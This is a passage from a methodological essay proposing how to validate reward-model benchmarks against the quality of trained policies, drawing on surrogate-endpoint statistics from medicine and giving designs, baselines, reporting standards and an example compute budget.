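Results on training speed have to include failed runs, meaning those that never reach the chosen level. Suppose that only one of three runs with one reward model reaches that level, at step 200, while all three runs with another reach it, at steps 260, 270 and 280. Averaging only the successful runs makes the first reward model look faster. If a paper instead ranks failed runs after all successful ones, the second reward model has a median of 270 steps, and the first has no median because two of its three runs failed.

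## A sufficient validation study and its cost

Researchers have no agreed standard for validating a reward-model benchmark, so the design in this section is a proposal. It borrows from medicine, where statisticians have worked for decades on the similar problem of when a quick measurement can replace the outcome patients care about.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A measurement that replaces such an outcome is called a surrogate endpoint. For example, trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes and deaths, which makes them shorter, smaller and cheaper. Estimates of how many trials use a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting such trials.

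A surrogate measure can improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats could be suppressed and randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, more than double the death rate on placebo (26 of 743).

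In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that would exclude surrogates like this one. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment should give no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

*Informed decision‐making* sets out Prentice's own version of the criterion, which uses the rate of deaths or other events over time. The heart drugs fail the criterion because patients with equally few extra beats had different chances of dying, depending on whether they took a drug.

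For a benchmark, the criterion means that two reward models with the same score should produce equally good policies, however else they differ. RewardBench 2 fails this test in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, where a reward model built on Tulu scored 68.5 and produced a policy that averaged 59.8, while one built on Llama scored 69.5 and its policy averaged 56.4.

Probably no benchmark would meet Prentice's criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* says that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to check it. Statisticians therefore began to compare many trials.

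Manyara and colleagues ask for two kinds of evidence. Within a trial, patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes. Across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. One of their examples, parathyroid hormone, has only the first kind. Patients with very high levels die more often and break more bones, but that doesn't show that lowering the hormone helps them. Blood pressure has both. In 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. This evidence still may not extend to renal denervation, a procedure that lowers blood pressure without drugs.

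Few surrogates are this well supported. In a review of cancer trials, 52% of surrogates had a correlation with overall survival of 0.7 or less across trials, and only 23% reached 0.85. PPE's correlation of 0.77 would fall between those thresholds, but its confidence interval, from 0.22 to 0.95, extends past both.

### Training setups as trials

A training setup corresponds to a trial, the reward models to the treatments, the benchmark score to the surrogate, and the quality of the trained policy to the outcome. Most validation studies are therefore like a single trial with several treatments, and they can't show whether the result would hold in another trial. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives good reason to doubt that it would, because the best of its 13 reward models for one initial policy was the worst for the other three.

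The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Blood pressure changes during treatment and is part of how the drugs prevent strokes. A benchmark score is fixed before training starts and has no effect on the policy, so it is more like a laboratory test of a drug than a measurement on a patient. Trials have hundreds of patients per treatment, while a setup has only a few runs per reward model. Reward models also differ in size, data and base model simultaneously, so a benchmark may predict policy quality only because larger reward models both score higher and produce better policies. One difference favours AI researchers, who can start every run from the same policy.

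### Before training starts

The team should first publish a plan that states the claim, the benchmark metric, the setups, the stopping rule, the main analysis, and the result that would count as success. Medicine has a checklist for such plans, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*.

A team can choose a metric without new training runs by comparing candidates on the policies that Malik et al., Frick et al. and Shang et al. have already trained and scored. This works only if the team's own test leaves out the reward models used to train those policies.

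The reward models in the test should cover the range that users will choose from. The 13 in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* are a good example, with published RewardBench 2 scores from 30.6 to 84.1, but six come from one series, which a limit of two per developer would prevent. If users will download finished reward models, the test should include many that don't match the policy. If the team adds deliberately spoiled reward models as controls, it should exclude them from the main correlation and list them under their own heading, as Malik and colleagues do in their appendix.

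Each reward model then gets the same number of tuning runs, the same stopping rule and at least three seeds, with its scores rescaled to a common spread. The team should test the policies on prompts that appear in neither the benchmark nor the training data. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of their benchmark's prompts from unpublished conversations and checked them for overlap with 20 common tests. Testing on new prompts takes little extra work, though it may not change the result much. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, policies improved almost as much on unseen prompts as on training prompts.

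### Baselines and trivial predictors

A validation study must include the untrained policy in its comparison. Otherwise it can rank reward models without showing that some of them failed to improve the policy. It should also include an older benchmark and test whether the new one correlates better with policy performance. *PRMB* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results (p ≈ 0.036), against 0.633 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067), and concludes that its own signal is more reliable. Those p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models. In a sample that small, if two models are two places apart in both rankings, swapping them in one ranking is enough to produce the entire difference.

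A benchmark should also predict policy performance better than measures that need no benchmark, such as the reward model's size. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model was about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition than one trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, although results on programming differed by less than 1%.

In the *R-Align* experiment, size alone has a correlation of 0.61 with policy quality across the six Qwen3 reward models. Label accuracy on RewardBench 2 is only slightly higher, at 0.66, while the paper's fidelity score reaches 0.81. The seventh reward model was the largest and trained the worst policy, so size is not a reliable guide either. In PPE, size has a Spearman correlation of −0.42 with Arena score, while accuracy on human votes has one of 0.67, so PPE clearly passes this test.

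RewardBench 2 predicts policy quality less well than a yes-or-no check of whether the reward model matches the policy in base model and training prompts. Among the 14 sound reward models in its PPO experiment, benchmark scores have a correlation of −0.72 with policy quality, while the check has a correlation of 0.90. The 0.90 is probably too high, because RewardBench 2 identified the importance of matching from these same runs, but the check doesn't require running the benchmark.

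A validation study should also train a policy with a reward model that scores answers only by their length. This would show how many Arena points a policy can gain simply by changing the length of its answers, and so how much of the other policies' gains might have the same cause. Frick and colleagues tested such a reward model on PPE but did not train a policy with it. It picked the correct answer in 46% of the checkable pairs on average, and in 31% of the programming pairs, so PPE's checkable part does not favour long answers.

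### Forecasts for new reward models

A correlation describes reward models that have already been used to train policies, but a developer needs a forecast for one that hasn't. Manyara and colleagues recommend leave-one-out validation, which sets aside each data point in turn, fits the relationship to the rest and measures the error in forecasting the omitted point. With PPE's nine policies, forecasts from accuracy on human votes miss by an average of 12 Arena points. Without the benchmark, forecasting each policy's score as the average of the other eight misses by an average of 17. The benchmark therefore reduces the error by about 30%, which is useful but less than a correlation of 0.71 might suggest.

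They also recommend testing the forecast on trials from outside the original set. RewardBench 2's PPO experiment shows why. A line fitted to the 12 reward models that match the policy, where the correlation is 0.88, forecasts average scores of about 62 to 64 for the five mismatched ones. Their policies scored between 54.5 and 58.5, so the forecasts were off by 6.3 points on average. Using the average of the 12 matched policies as the forecast for all five would have reduced that error to 1.4 points. This is a harsh test because the five differ in kind from the 12, but a developer who downloads the top reward model from a leaderboard faces the same situation.

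The best test would use reward models released after the benchmark. Developers may tune their reward models to a popular benchmark, which can weaken the link between its scores and policy quality. Malik and colleagues suspect this has happened to the original RewardBench, because scores on it and RewardBench 2 agree less well for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves.

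### What to report

The paper should give a confidence interval, the selection regret in each setup, the correlation with each reward model left out in turn, and the full table of scores. In PPE, the correlation is 0.71, but it falls to 0.55 without Athene-RM-70B and rises to 0.82 without Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. Leaving out all of one developer's models is more informative. Without both Athene reward models, which share authors with the benchmark, the correlation falls to 0.28.

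An interval can't replace the check of leaving out one model at a time if it accounts for the wrong source of variation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports an interval from −0.76 to −0.36 for a correlation with sycophancy in one environment, calculated by resampling seeds rather than models. Although the whole interval is negative, leaving out one model at a time could make the association disappear or even reverse, and the paper rightly calls the result "not robust".

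Another figure worth copying from medicine is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate from which doctors can confidently predict a benefit to patients. The equivalent here is the smallest benchmark lead of one reward model over another from which a developer can confidently expect a better policy. In a straight-line fit for PPE, 80% confidence requires a lead of about four percentage points. A 95% prediction interval would exclude zero only with a lead of about 25 points, but the nine reward models' scores span only ten.

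### An example budget

Malik and colleagues report that each of their 17 PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. The budget below applies that figure to a study with 27 reward models, enough to give an observed correlation of 0.8 a lower confidence limit of 0.6. The study has four setups, which pair each of two initial policies from different families with each of two training algorithms.

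| Part of the study | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 reward models × 3 seeds × 4 setups | 324 | 248,832 |
| Length-only reward model × 3 seeds × 4 setups | 12 | 9,216 |
| 2 spoiled reward models × 1 seed × 4 setups | 8 | 6,144 |
| Shared tuning, 5 runs per setup | 20 | 15,360 |
| Total | 364 | 279,552 |

The budget assumes that every algorithm takes as much compute as PPO and that all the reward models can share one set of tuned settings once their scores are rescaled. Tuning each reward model separately would take far more compute. The total is about five times the 55,000 GPU-hours used for the entire RewardBench 2 project. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $560,000, excluding payment for human votes.

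The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer seeds. A team could run every reward model once in each setup, then run nine of them twice more to estimate the noise. That reduces the main part from 324 runs to 180 and keeps all 27 data points. The nine should be chosen at random, since repeating only surprising runs would bias the estimate.

### The least evidence for each claim

Most benchmark papers don't need a study this large, because they could make a smaller claim.

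| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The benchmark finds a flaw in reward models. | Checked labels, and the same flaw on new items. No policies. |
| It predicts best-of-N results. | About 75 reward models from many developers, tested on answers from the kind of model that users will sample from. |
| It ranks trained policies in one setup. | About 27 reward models, a lower limit of at least 0.6, and a correlation that survives leaving out any one developer and beats the trivial predictors. |
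| It picks the best reward model. | Selection regret below a limit set in advance, on several fresh sets of reward models, with repeated runs for the leading ones. |
| It predicts how training will go. | Curves of true quality for every run, failures included, and at least ten seeds per reward model for claims about stability. |
| It does all this in any setup. | No finite study is enough. Success in each of four varied setups supports a claim about setups like those. |

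The numbers are judgement calls. A team that accepts a lower limit of 0.4 needs fewer reward models, as long as it states that limit before it sees the results. Testing whether a benchmark can pick the best reward model requires several sets of reward models, because one success is weak evidence. The reward model that scored highest on PPE did train the best of the nine policies, but a random pick would do so one time in nine.

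### Who can afford it

Only one group would need to train the policies, though that may take a large laboratory. If it published each policy's quality, any other team could validate a new benchmark by scoring the same 27 reward models. This would take less than four hours at the eight minutes that Malik and colleagues report for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Spread over 20 benchmarks, the training would come to about 14,000 GPU-hours per benchmark, roughly what Malik and colleagues used for their own 17 PPO runs.

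Shang and colleagues have already published their code and a small pool of results from 13 reward models with four initial policies, so a team can compute four correlations without training anything. The policies are small, and a gold reward model judged them, but this is still more than most benchmark papers include.

A shared pool would become less reliable with use, because if many teams try many metrics on the same policies, some metrics will fit them by luck. To limit this, the group that runs the pool could keep the results for a third of the reward models secret and test each benchmark on them once. It would also have to add new reward models regularly, or the pool would stop representing what developers use.

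Teams that train their own policies can save money by stopping early. Suppose a team plans to look at its results three times and divides the 5% error rate equally between the looks. If the correlation after the first 12 reward models in one setup is below 0.3, the team can stop, because the confidence interval excludes a true correlation of 0.8. With three seeds per reward model, it will have used 36 runs, a tenth of the planned runs. The team has to decide in advance when it will look, because if it checks after every run and stops when the correlation is high, it will overstate the correlation.

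### Small policies and ageing benchmarks

Savings often come from training small policies, which may not represent large ones. Medicine has the same problem. Manyara and colleagues cite a review which found that the value of progression-free survival (the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse) as a surrogate varied with the treatment and with the cancer's site and stage. Negative results can also be overgeneralized. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the heart-drug trial's result to conditions the trial had not included.

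As a reasonable compromise, a team could take five reward models from across the range of scores and use each to train one large policy. If the large policies rank in the same order as the small ones, which would happen by chance one time in 120, the team has some reason to extend its claim to large policies. If the order changes by more than noise would explain, the team should limit its claim to small policies.

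Reward models may outgrow the benchmark before the study ends. The 364 runs would take two years on one group of 16 GPUs but 73 days on ten such groups, so the delay depends mostly on budget. A team can also release its benchmark immediately as a diagnostic and add the claim that it predicts policy performance later. Revised versions would need checking again, but with a shared pool that takes hours.

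### Is a weak signal better than none?

A developer has to choose some reward model, so even a weak forecast could be useful if it beats a random pick. The table uses results from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* to compare the selection regret of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest published RewardBench 2 score, with the average regret of a random pick.

| Initial policy | Top of RewardBench 2 | Random pick from all 13 | Random pick without internlm2-1.8b |
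|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21% | 54% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 24% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 14% | 3% |

The benchmark's choice of reward model beat a random pick for two of the four starting policies, the same two that collapsed when trained with internlm2-1.8b. Among the other 12 reward models, the benchmark's choice never beat a random pick. The benchmark gives internlm2-1.8b a low score of 39.0, but it scores RM-Gemma-2B even lower, at 30.6, and training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the second-best policy from two of the four starting policies.

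A weak signal helps only if higher benchmark scores go with better policies in the developer's own setup, and that can't be assumed. It is safer to use the benchmark to discard reward models with obvious flaws, then do short training runs with three or four of the rest, including at least one that matches the policy.

A team that can't afford more policies can still claim less, at no cost. CONSORT-Surrogate asks researchers to state in the abstract that their main outcome is a surrogate, and to say how well it has been validated for the treatment and patients in question. In an analysis of medical trials published in 2005 and 2006, only 37 of the 109 reports that relied on a surrogate discussed its validity. PPE's abstract might likewise state that accuracy on human votes had a correlation of 0.71 with users' ratings (95% interval 0.08 to 0.93) across nine policies trained with DPO from one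 initial model.
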